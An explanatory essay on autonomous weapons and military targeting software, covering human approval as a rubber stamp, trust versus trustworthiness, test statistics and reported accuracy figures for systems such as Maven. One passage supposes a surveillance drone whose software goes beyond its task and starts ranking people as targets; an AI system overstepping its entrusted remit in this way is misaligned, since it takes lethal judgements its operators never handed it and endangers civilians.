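# Trust and trustworthiness in autonomous weapons, and when human approval becomes a rubber stamp

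## Autonomous weapons and the people who supervise them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets from sensor data without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides what to do. Armed forces use both, and they generally keep a person in the process to approve a strike, halt one that is going wrong, or judge beforehand whether a weapon is fit to activate. Whether that person prevents mistakes depends partly on trust, meaning their willingness to depend on the machine, partly on trustworthiness, meaning whether the machine merits that trust, and partly on working conditions. Someone with a few seconds and a single screen can approve a strike without checking anything, and such an approval is called a rubber stamp.

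Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that militaries have used computerised aids for decades, for instance to detect objects in the sky for air defence. Those older programs typically follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how they get from input to output. Autonomous weapons need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines among them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for use in international talks.

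### From detection to strike

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into a cycle of four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and work can return to an earlier phase. To illustrate the middle of the cycle, suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher stands beside a farmhouse.

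A drone's camera picks up the truck. Software can do this first step, scanning more video for shapes of interest than any team of analysts could watch. In the next step, identification, an image-recognition program may label the truck a launcher and attach a confidence score, while an analyst compares the picture with older satellite images or intercepted radio traffic. When the target is a person, the inference is less direct. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark someone as a possible target because data on his daily movements and habits resemble data on people already under suspicion. Software can also track a target once somebody has chosen it. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone location to alert its operators when a particular person arrives at a particular place.

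The launcher is now a nomination, meaning a target that a system or an analyst proposes for human approval. Software can produce and rank nominations, and the ranking influences which targets a busy officer looks at and which ones wait.

Staff then check whether the launcher is a lawful target, estimate who may be inside the farmhouse and how far a given weapon's blast would reach, and look for a munition or a time of day that would put fewer people at risk. Some commentators quoted by Blanchard and Bruun suggest that AI could improve estimates of collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, by mapping critical infrastructure. One American company has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose the munition for a given target.

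A commander with the right authority then approves or rejects the strike. If the commander approves, a crew fires, and the munition may steer itself over the last stretch. Afterwards, software can help assess the damage.

A machine can take part in each of these steps, and it can take over the approval too, meaning that a weapon may attack the launcher without anyone having approved that particular launcher as a target. Even when the commander does decide, he or she works from a label, a score, a map and an estimate that were produced elsewhere, and may not know which of them came from software.

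### Weapons that act and software that advises

Decision-support systems can be used throughout the targeting cycle, and a person makes the decision about each specific target. An autonomous weapon operates only in the execution phase. People decide beforehand what type of target it will attack, in what area and for how long, and the weapon then selects the specific target, such as a particular truck.

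Suppose the truck by the farmhouse is carrying irrigation pipes. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies it as a launcher will attack it unless something intervenes. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake does no damage until a person accepts the label and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect, and they conclude that safety measures for decision support have to centre on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

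Four systems come up again and again in discussions of the subject:

- Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, either on an operator's command or automatically.
- Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard combat system, which connects radars, computers and missile launchers and also has automatic modes.
- Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to press reports whose account Israel's military disputes, marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups for possible attack.
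- Maven Smart System is software that gathers feeds from satellites, drones and other sensors on a shared map and helps American and NATO staffs turn detections into targets.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot, and home in on the target at the end. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. So an operator who sends a munition against the four launchers on the screen has selected the targets, whereas one who sends it against any launcher of that model in the valley has left the selection to the weapon.

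In use, the two categories overlap. A Patriot crew in manual mode decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the same equipment engages targets without them. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire-control equipment, so that its output automatically points a weapon at the target. Blanchard and Bruun infer that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to. If they are right, one can tell little from a system's name about how much its operator does.

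### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes the operator's role by its position relative to a "loop", the sequence that runs from sensing to firing.

| Term | Role of the person | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve the target | No strike | Javelin, an anti-tank missile: the gunner locks it on to a vehicle, and it guides itself after launch |
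| On the loop | May veto the engagement | The strike goes ahead | Patriot in auto-fire mode, with a crew watching |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and has no part in the engagement | The strike goes ahead and nobody can halt it | Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on radars transmitting there |

The Congressional Research Service's primer matches these terms to the American categories: "in the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous, "on the loop" to human-supervised, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, but the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, noted this overlap in the directive's first version. An American official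 who speaks of autonomous weapons may therefore mean a weapon under human supervision, such as a Patriot battery with a full crew at the screens.

The main weakness of these terms is that they describe what the equipment allows. Human Rights Watch tried to correct this in 2012 by classing some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" if their supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. No comparable correction exists for in-the-loop weapons, although a person who must press a button can press it without looking.

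American policy on this point is changing. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised targeting doctrine. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the table's terms, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine's passage on monitoring describes only future systems. The 2023 directive is also due to be replaced. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an updated version in June 2026. The deadline is 90 days, according to Bloomberg.

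Human-machine teaming is a looser idea than the loop, in which people and machines divide a task and adjust to each other as they work. For example, an analyst narrows the search to one road, the software re-ranks its detections, the analyst rejects two false ones, and the software drops similar shapes from the list. The person influences the result more through many small corrections than through a single yes or no. How well the team works depends heavily on calibration, which is how closely the person's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness.

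### What the reviewer is there to check

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. A reviewer is there largely to make sure these duties are met.

Distinction requires the attacker to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. The attacker has to judge whether the truck by the farmhouse is a launcher.

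Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Even if the truck is definitely a launcher, the strike may be unlawful because of the people in the house.

Precautions are the practical steps an attacker takes to fulfil the other two duties. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target, must choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

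People make these judgements at different times with autonomous weapons and with decision support. The user of an autonomous weapon makes them before activation, and they can become outdated if, for example, a family returns to the farmhouse an hour after launch. According to A News, a Turkish outlet, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A person using decision support judges later and with a particular target in view, but relies on what the software has filtered and presented. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on advice that is only probable reduces the attention to circumstances that the law expects. States agree that legal responsibility stays with people in both cases. How much of the judging a person may hand to a machine remains in dispute, as does the related standard of "meaningful human control", under which people must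 have real and informed influence over the use of force.

### When an approval is a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the target nomination was correct. Let *P*(approve | correct) be the probability that a reviewer approves a correct nomination, and *P*(approve | wrong) the probability that the same reviewer approves a wrong one. If the two are equal, the review does not separate correct nominations from wrong ones. The further *P*(approve | wrong) falls below *P*(approve | correct), the more useful the review is.

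The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell correct nominations from wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything lets through all 10 errors. A second reviewer rejects one nomination in ten at random, which leaves an average of 90 strikes, 9 of them errors, so the share of bad strikes is still 10 per cent. A third approves all 90 correct nominations and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The third reviewer approves 92 nominations, more than the second, but is the only one of the three who reduces the share of bad strikes.

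Nobody can observe what the reviewer of a single strike would have done if the nomination had been different. Three questions about the circumstances can substitute for that observation.

1. Could the person have detected an error? A commander who sees a label, a score and one cropped image cannot tell irrigation pipes from launch tubes if the picture does not show the difference.
2. Had the person the power to stop the strike? An adviser whose objection goes into a file while the mission proceeds had no such power. Neither has an operator whose abort command cannot reach the weapon.
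3. Was there time to do both? The two tasks come one after the other, so their times add up. If checking the image takes four minutes and the missile arrives in two, a working abort button is of no help.

If the answer to any of the three questions is no, the approval is a rubber stamp with respect to that error. Even if all three answers are yes, a person who could have stopped a bad strike may still approve it, because they trust the machine too much or because their superiors want results.

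The tests apply to both autonomous weapons and decision-support software. When a strike relies on decision support, they apply to the human's approval of the nominated target. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, can at worst make such software effectively an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves what it recommends. When a weapon has a human on the loop, the supervisor approves an attack by not vetoing it, which is meaningful only if the supervisor could have noticed a mistake and stopped the attack in time.

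When a weapon operates with humans out of the loop, the last human approval is the decision to activate it. At that point, the supervisor needs to check whether the weapon was tested for the conditions it will face. The supervisor can intervene only by refusing to launch it or by setting tighter limits on area, duration and type of target. Militaries want such weapons partly because they can operate where an enemy jams communications, but in those places nobody can correct a mistake after launch.

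## How trust differs from trustworthiness

Trust is a state of the person deciding whether to depend on a weapon, while trustworthiness is a property of the weapon and varies with the task and setting. The two can change separately. An impressive demonstration can raise an operator's trust without changing the weapon. A faulty update can make the weapon worse while the operator, who has no way of noticing, trusts it as much as before.

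Reliance is the observable act of using the machine or following its output. It often, but not always, accompanies trust. Devitt (2018) describes people who use online services while knowing that the companies may share their data. These people rely on systems that they do not trust and that are not trustworthy. Similarly, a missile crew with only seconds to act may switch to automatic mode without trusting it, because aiming by hand would be worse. An observer can tell that the crew relies on automatic mode, but not much about whether they trust it.

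### Good will and mere reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their good will. Customers who learn that somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves may have no choice but to keep shopping there. They can rely on security guards to frighten off the poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, without trusting anyone. They trust the shopkeeper only if they count on him to want them unharmed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, also relied on him without trusting him, so he might have disappointed them by sleeping in but would not have let them down.

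Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Many later philosophers treated all broken trust as betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that they overlook the milder case of letting someone down, which Baier had allowed for.

Baier holds that trust depends on good will, so by her standard nobody can trust a missile battery, which has only dependable habits. Research on automation uses the word more broadly, to mean a willingness to depend on a machine under uncertainty, and a crew can trust its battery in that sense. Other parts of Baier's account apply to machines quite well, including her view that trust is a relation among three things, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. The question "Does the crew trust the drone?" is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the crew is trusting the drone with.

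Baier also observes that trust gives the trusted party limited discretion. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her motives, because the parents did not entrust her with the decor. Similarly, if a unit sends a drone to watch a road and the drone's software starts ranking the people there as targets, it has gone beyond its task, even if the ranking is good.

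### Well-placed trust

Organisations that introduce a new technology often want people to trust it more. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013), in *How to trust intelligently*, calls more trust a stupid aim. She wants people to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not. In her view, trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the relevant matters. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their money.

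Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, although misplaced trust can be very valuable to someone who wants to deceive them. In arms procurement, a company that sells targeting software benefits from its users' confidence whether or not the software deserves it. A survey that finds users are confident in the software is therefore only weak evidence that the software is trustworthy.

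Honesty is the hardest of O'Neill's criteria to apply to a machine. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is an accurate confidence score. If a program gives many detections a score of 90 per cent, about nine in ten of them should be correct.

Even with accurate scores and thorough tests, people would still need trust. A lecture text on a University of Cambridge website makes the general point that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that someone with a proof does not need it. Testing a weapon reduces uncertainty about how it will behave, but the person who launches it in a new place still accepts some.

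A person may or may not trust a machine to do a particular task, and the machine may or may not be trustworthy at it, so there are four combinations. The table illustrates them with an officer who uses software that labels vehicles as rocket launchers.

| | Software is trustworthy for this task | Software is not trustworthy for this task |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Well-placed trust: the officer accepts sound labels and saves time | Over-trust: the officer accepts a "launcher" label on a truck full of irrigation pipes |
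| Low trust | Under-trust: the officer dismisses a sound label, and the launcher fires | Well-placed distrust: the officer checks every label independently or stops using the software |

In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) warn against both over-trust and under-trust. Over-trust is the more obvious danger to civilians, but under-trust can kill them too. If the software warns that a family has returned to the farmhouse beside a targeted launcher, an officer who has stopped believing its warnings may approve a strike that a more trusting colleague would have held back.

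The table is a simplification, because trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and how much trustworthiness is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. A program that is right 80 per cent of the time may be adequate for choosing which video an analyst watches next but inadequate for choosing whom to attack. One also cannot tell from the result of a single strike which cell of the table applies. An officer who accepts every label from poor software will sometimes hit a real launcher but is still trusting the software too much.

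### What trust rests on, and how well it fits

John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how people work with machines, set out an influential model in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They distinguish three kinds of information on which a person's trust can rest:

- Performance is what the machine does, including its record of success and failure.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its method suits the situation.
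- Purpose is what the designers built the machine to do, and whether the present use falls within that intention.

Chiou and Jessica Lee (not John Lee) note in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that past research has found that all three affect people's trust and their decisions to rely on a machine.

Lee and See describe three aspects of how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is the overall match between trust and trustworthiness. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is high, a large fall in capability produces a large fall in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the machine, or to a particular time and situation, rather than to the whole machine at all times.

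Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. In a hypothetical example, a small drone flies to a valley and marks the people it sees there as combatants or civilians.

The drone reached the right place in 198 of 200 test flights. Its navigation is easy to assess because anybody can see where it ended up. It compares satellite signals with a map of the terrain, which is a suitable method unless someone jams the signals, and its designers built it for this purpose. An operator therefore has good reason to trust the drone to reach the valley.

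The software has learned to recognise the shape of a rifle, which is at best a clue to whether someone is a combatant. A man walking along the edge of a field with something long in his hands may be carrying a hoe, and even if it is a rifle, he may be a farmer protecting his animals. A fighter who has put his weapon down looks like anybody else. The software's track record is also hard to compile, because after a strike there may be nobody who can say reliably who the dead man was.

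Suppose that tests nevertheless show that the software correctly identifies 90 per cent of combatants and 90 per cent of farmers. The valley contains 10 combatants and 90 farmers. On average, the software will mark 9 combatants and 9 farmers for attack, so half of the people it marks are farmers.

An operator's trust is badly calibrated if she reads "90 per cent accurate" and expects nine in ten of the drone's marks to be right when only five in ten are. Her trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when haze lowers that figure to two in ten. It lacks specificity if she believes the marks because she has often seen the drone navigate correctly, which is an easy mistake to make when one machine does both.

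A system's trustworthiness depends on the setting as well as the function. David Danks, a philosopher interviewed in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, says researchers have become very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts. Such systems are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in or noticing that it has changed. If the drone's software cannot detect that it has left the kind of country where its makers tested it, the operator has to notice this herself and trust the drone less.

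Chiou and Lee doubt that giving operators more information will be enough. Too much information can tire operators, who may then leave both decisions and the feeling of responsibility to the machine. They propose also considering "responsivity", a machine's ability to anticipate what its user needs and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive drone would warn the operator that the light was too poor for its labels to be reliable before she had to act on one. So far, Chiou and Lee have drawn up criteria and compared them with earlier studies, but they have not yet tested the measure on people.

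### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish trust that depends only on judgements of predictability or reliability from a deeper, interpersonal trust that depends on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their work on weapons is based on a comparison Danks draws in an article reposted by the website Ethical Psychology (2017). He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down. His wife sometimes surprises him, but he trusts her because he understands her beliefs, values and personality.

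Roff and Danks call the two kinds of trust "thin" and "thick" in their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a vehicle. They need thick trust in one another, because battlefields change quickly and no training can cover every situation. Roff and Danks argue that an autonomous weapon fits neither pattern. It can behave in new ways even in familiar surroundings, so soldiers will struggle to predict what it will do. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so they are unlikely to understand why it does it. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

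Whether thin trust is enough depends largely on the weapon. The argument here concerns weapons that can form plans beyond an immediate goal and respond to changes of context. Harpy, a munition that dives on transmitting radars, is autonomous by most definitions but behaves fairly predictably, so thin trust might well suffice for it.

Whether autonomy reduces trust also depends on what the soldier has to predict. In the Increment interview, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He would not know in advance how it would move through the room or what it would count as hostile. A commander could probably accept not knowing the route, but not knowing whom the robot will treat as an enemy is a reason not to send it in. The conclusion that autonomy reduces trust is therefore much stronger for weapons that can choose targets than for weapons that can choose a path.

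Roff and Danks suggest three possible routes to trust, which may all be necessary. A specialised soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as soldiers already do with animals. The weapon could train with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. And armed forces could change how they develop and buy such weapons so that everyone involved understands them. A British training card on military AI, Military Ethics' *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, gives a rather different version of their advice, which omits the handler and lists better operator training, transparent design and continuing evaluation.

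### Whether civilians could trust a robot army

Armed forces want the trust of the public and allied states as well as that of operators, according to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024). In 2011 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that an army composed mainly of robots could not win a counter-insurgency, a war against fighters who hide among civilians, because winning one requires those civilians' trust.

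Simpson gave two reasons. First, he thought the most important kind of trust involves expecting others to act from good character, which robots do not have. If they ever acquired it, they would matter morally as soldiers do, so sending them to die in soldiers' place would have no moral benefit. Second, a state that risks only machines has little to lose by withdrawing, so civilians would doubt its commitment.

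Simpson's first reason probably sets too high a standard. A villager at a checkpoint rarely knows the character of the soldier facing her. She may let him search her car because the army punishes theft and the last ten patrols behaved well. Similar evidence could exist for robots. Simpson would regard relying on it as mere prediction, but prediction may be enough at a checkpoint. The argument about commitment could support either conclusion, since a government that is not losing soldiers is also under less pressure at home to withdraw. Only evidence from actual populations could settle how civilians would interpret the use of robots.

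Simpson has also argued, with Müller, that killer robots can be morally permissible (*Just War and Robots' Killings*, 2015). The two positions are compatible because a state may be permitted to use a weapon that is a poor way to win over a population.

### Humans as handlers

Nathan Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the idea of the handler much further. He starts from work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words ordinary people use about trust. The words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Malle and Ullman call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust.

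A targeting system can score well on performance but badly on morality. Wood describes one that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but takes no account of nearby civilians. Another strikes less consistently because its designers built in restraint. Ranking the two on a single scale of trustworthiness would hide this difference. Trust also depends on the mission. A regular army fighting a comparable enemy might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would find useless and alarming.

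Wood thinks trust is possible without transparency. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and an opaque system that worked as intended under a great many test conditions would earn trust in its capability and reliability. He thinks operators need the kind of familiarity a handler has with a dog. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch on command, but the retriever bolts over obstacles while the guide dog looks after its owner, and the handler knows from the dog's training which to expect.

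Wood proposes that a system's future handlers be present from its training onwards. They would learn what data it trains on and what mistakes it makes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether conditions permit its use, halt a strike that looked too dangerous for civilians, and bear responsibility for the result. Afterwards they would help the technicians work out what went wrong. Wood hopes this experience would also give them reliable "gut feelings" when there is no time to check the data.

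The proposal is attractive because it attaches trust to particular functions and conditions, which Lee and See call specificity, and makes one identifiable person responsible for refusing to launch. A handler who has spent weeks trying to fool a classifier with hoes and irrigation pipes should also know more about its limits than one who has only read the manual.

Wood's argument is weak where it relies on handlers' gut feelings. He concedes in a footnote that familiarity with an animal does not automatically make its owner better at predicting it, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. He offers no trial in which handlers of military AI predicted its errors better than ordinary operators. A dog also changes little from week to week, whereas a software update can change a classifier across an entire fleet, so a handler's instincts about the previous version may mislead. Wood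 himself points out that networked systems can spread one mistake across many weapons, and that machines fail for different reasons than animals do, such as corrupted data rather than fear.

Soldiers can also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, though armies buy such robots partly to spare soldiers that kind of risk. Wood wants handlers to know a system well without becoming too attached to lose it, and expects that armed forces will have to keep searching for the right balance.

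### Is it a mistake to speak of trusting a machine?

Some philosophers would reject much of this vocabulary. If trust means counting on another's good will, then applying it to a weapon is a category mistake, because a weapon cannot care about anyone's interests. People can only predict what it will do, and if it does something else, they have predicted wrongly but have not been let down.

One reply is that engineers and soldiers use "trust" for something real, whatever philosophers call it: an operator's willingness to depend on a machine. People can die when that willingness is too high or too low. Tavani's *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* goes further and holds that humans and artificial agents can have trust relationships, at several levels. For Cools and Maathuis, the answer depends on whether one regards the weapon as a tool, which needs only to be reliable and predictable,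 or as a moral agent, which has to meet a higher standard.

Wood tries to avoid that choice. He holds that handlers should view AI systems as collaborators, whether or not the systems are agents, because people who see a system as a mere tool may forget that it can surprise them. The worry is reasonable, but his remedy encourages soldiers to see the machine as something it may not be, and the example of the soldier under machine-gun fire shows that this can be dangerous. A warning that the tool is unpredictable would convey the same caution.

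The best reply to the objection is that trust in a weapon is often really trust in a group of people. A soldier who says she trusts her weapon may mean that she trusts those who built it, tested it and decided to field it. In Baier's terms, she trusts them with her own life and with the lives of the people in the farmhouse. They are capable of good will, and they can betray her, for instance by hiding a failed test. O'Neill's criteria of reliability, competence and honesty apply literally to these people, who can also be blamed if they fall short.

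This reply answers the charge of a category mistake, but the machine's own trustworthiness still matters. Honest and competent engineers can test a drone on a dry range and then see it fail in its first wet season. Responsibility is also spread across the teams that label the training images, write the code and run the tests, and it may be that none of them can vouch for the whole weapon. According to Danks, Western militaries would hold the person who deployed the weapon responsible if something went wrong. That person usually cannot repeat the tests, and so has to judge both the weapon and the people who recommend it. To do this well, he or she needs to know under what conditions they tested it, how it failed, and what they have changed since.

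## How a weapon's trustworthiness is tested

Testers can assess a weapon's trustworthiness only for a specific task and setting, and only once they have defined failure. For example, they might test whether software that labels rocket launchers mistakes no more than one civilian truck in a hundred for a launcher over farmland, in daylight and clear weather. A commander then has to judge whether the result also holds where the software will operate.

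### From a stated task to a claim

Engineers call the conditions in such a statement the operational design domain. The UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, requires developers to describe these conditions at the start, including the mix of inputs the software will receive.

Developers then gather labelled pictures in three sets. They fit the program to the training data and use the test data to judge when it has learned enough. A separate team uses the verification data to check the finished program. Otherwise, developers who keep adjusting a program until it scores well on certain pictures may end up with one that works only on those pictures. The ministry wants the verification data to come from a separate collection where possible, because splitting one collection at random does not fully solve the problem.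 If every launcher in the collection stood on the same parade ground, the program may have learned to recognise the parade ground, and it could still pass because the verification pictures would show the same place.

The verification data should also cover conditions at the edge of the domain and beyond it, such as dusk and fog for software meant for clear daylight. The software does not have to label trucks correctly in fog, but its developers must show that it behaves safely there, for instance by giving no label.

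Field trials put the software on the actual drone, with the camera, data link and users it will have in service. They can expose faults that don't show up in tests on still pictures. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, sent its first algorithms to a base in Somalia. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, says in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it marked far too many things. The analysts quickly stopped using it. Even thorough trials leave gaps, and Cools and Maathuis conclude that nobody can fully assure reliability in operations, because subsystems interact unpredictably and missions bring unexpected situations.

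The last step is to assemble the evidence into a claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses the US Department of Defense, proposes "assurance claims" that combine evidence ranging from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. The department would have to maintain each claim for as long as the system was in service. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a project may be able to argue that its AI adds no more risk than the person or equipment it replaces. If the evidence is too uncertain, the ministry forbids the use of AI for that purpose.

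### How many trials are enough

Testers need to evaluate a recogniser statistically, over many cases, because one failure does not prove that it is defective. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Testers can probably always find some such mistake, and users may well be satisfied if it happens once in 10,000 cases.

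A run of successes needs the same caution. Let *p* be the probability that a weapon fails in any one trial. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, then, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

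After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the weapon's failure rate is 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials don't show that, and a force that used the weapon 1,000 times could still see about 10 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000. Testers can run that many trials with stored pictures, but they can hardly fire that many missiles.

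If some trials fail, the bound is higher. The drone in the earlier example reached the right place on 198 of 200 flights. Its observed failure rate is 1 per cent, but the upper bound is about 3 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three hundred video frames of one parked truck amount to little more than a single trial. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* says that test cases must include all important inputs in proportion to how often they occur. JSP 936 notes that developers may need to over-represent rare classes in training so that the program learns to recognise them. If a team also tests with rare classes over-represented, it has to weight its results back to the real proportions before it quotes a failure rate.

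Proportional testing can include too few trials of rare situations. If trucks parked beside schools make up 1 per cent of what the software will see, 300 proportional trials include three of them. Three trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 60 per cent for such trucks. Testers need a separate, much larger sample of any situation in which a mistake would be especially grave.

### How many alarms are right

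An officer cannot tell from an error rate alone, however well measured, how often to believe an alarm. Suppose a recogniser correctly classifies 95 per cent of launchers and 95 per cent of other vehicles. The table shows its results for 1,000 vehicles.

| Launchers among the 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one in two) | 475 | 25 | 95% |
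| 50 (one in twenty) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The recogniser is equally good in every row, and only the base rate, the share of vehicles that are launchers, changes. When launchers are rare, ordinary vehicles are so numerous that false alarms from 5 per cent of them match or outnumber the correct alarms. This is why half of the people marked by the drone in the earlier example were farmers.

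Overall accuracy is 95 per cent in all three rows, so it does not reveal the problem. When one vehicle in twenty is a launcher, a program that never raised an alarm would also be 95 per cent accurate. A useful test report therefore gives separate error rates for targets and non-targets, and the officer combines them with an estimate, which may be poor, of how common targets are locally. A test range probably has a higher share of targets than a village does, so results from the range will tend to make the software look more reliable than it would be in the village.

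The same arithmetic helps explain why military planners might accept a cruder recogniser at sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson relays the argument that once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, everything left in it is essentially hostile. If 95 per cent of the vessels there were hostile, more than 99 per cent of the alarms from the recogniser in the table would be correct. The argument depends on the civilians having left.

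### Published accuracy figures

Most public figures for military recognisers come from journalists. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early figure from Defense One, a news site. Military Times collected several others in a 2026 article about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, compares two countries.

| System | Date and conditions | Reported result | Source |
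|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, drone video | A week into its first combat trials | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Maven | Pentagon data published in 2024 | About 60% of objects identified correctly, against 84% for human analysts; below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Military Times |
| Maven models | Afghanistan and the Philippines, date not given | 70% success in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy* |
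| Experimental US Air Force program | 2021, real conditions | About 25% accuracy, with stated confidence of 90% | Military Times |
| Automatic targeting by Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone company | 2026, mostly camouflaged targets | Fewer than half of targets captured | Military Times |

Military Times gives the 60 per cent figure in the present tense but credits the data to a 2024 Bloomberg report. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same pair of numbers and says they come from tests with analysts who worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Manson, who reports for Bloomberg, told Hendrix she saw a demonstration at the corps in about 2023 and then wrote a magazine article, so the tests probably date from 2023 or earlier. None of these accounts gives a measured accuracy for the version American forces used against Iran in 2026, which could be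 considerably better. The figures also cover only object recognition, which is one component of the Maven Smart System.

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Aero Center's figure measures how many targets the software misses, not how many of its alarms are false. The later tests of Maven may have been harder, so its fall from 80 to 60 per cent does not show that it became worse. No row gives the base rate, which an officer would need to estimate how many alarms are real.

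The direct comparison between the software and analysts is more informative. If software must pose no more risk than the people it replaces, a recogniser that scores 60 per cent is not an acceptable substitute for analysts who score 84 per cent. It may still help analysts if it finds things they overlook. Manson told Hendrix that in Somalia, after further work on how to use it, the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

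The Air Force program is the most worrying case in the table because its stated confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the program in 2021, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

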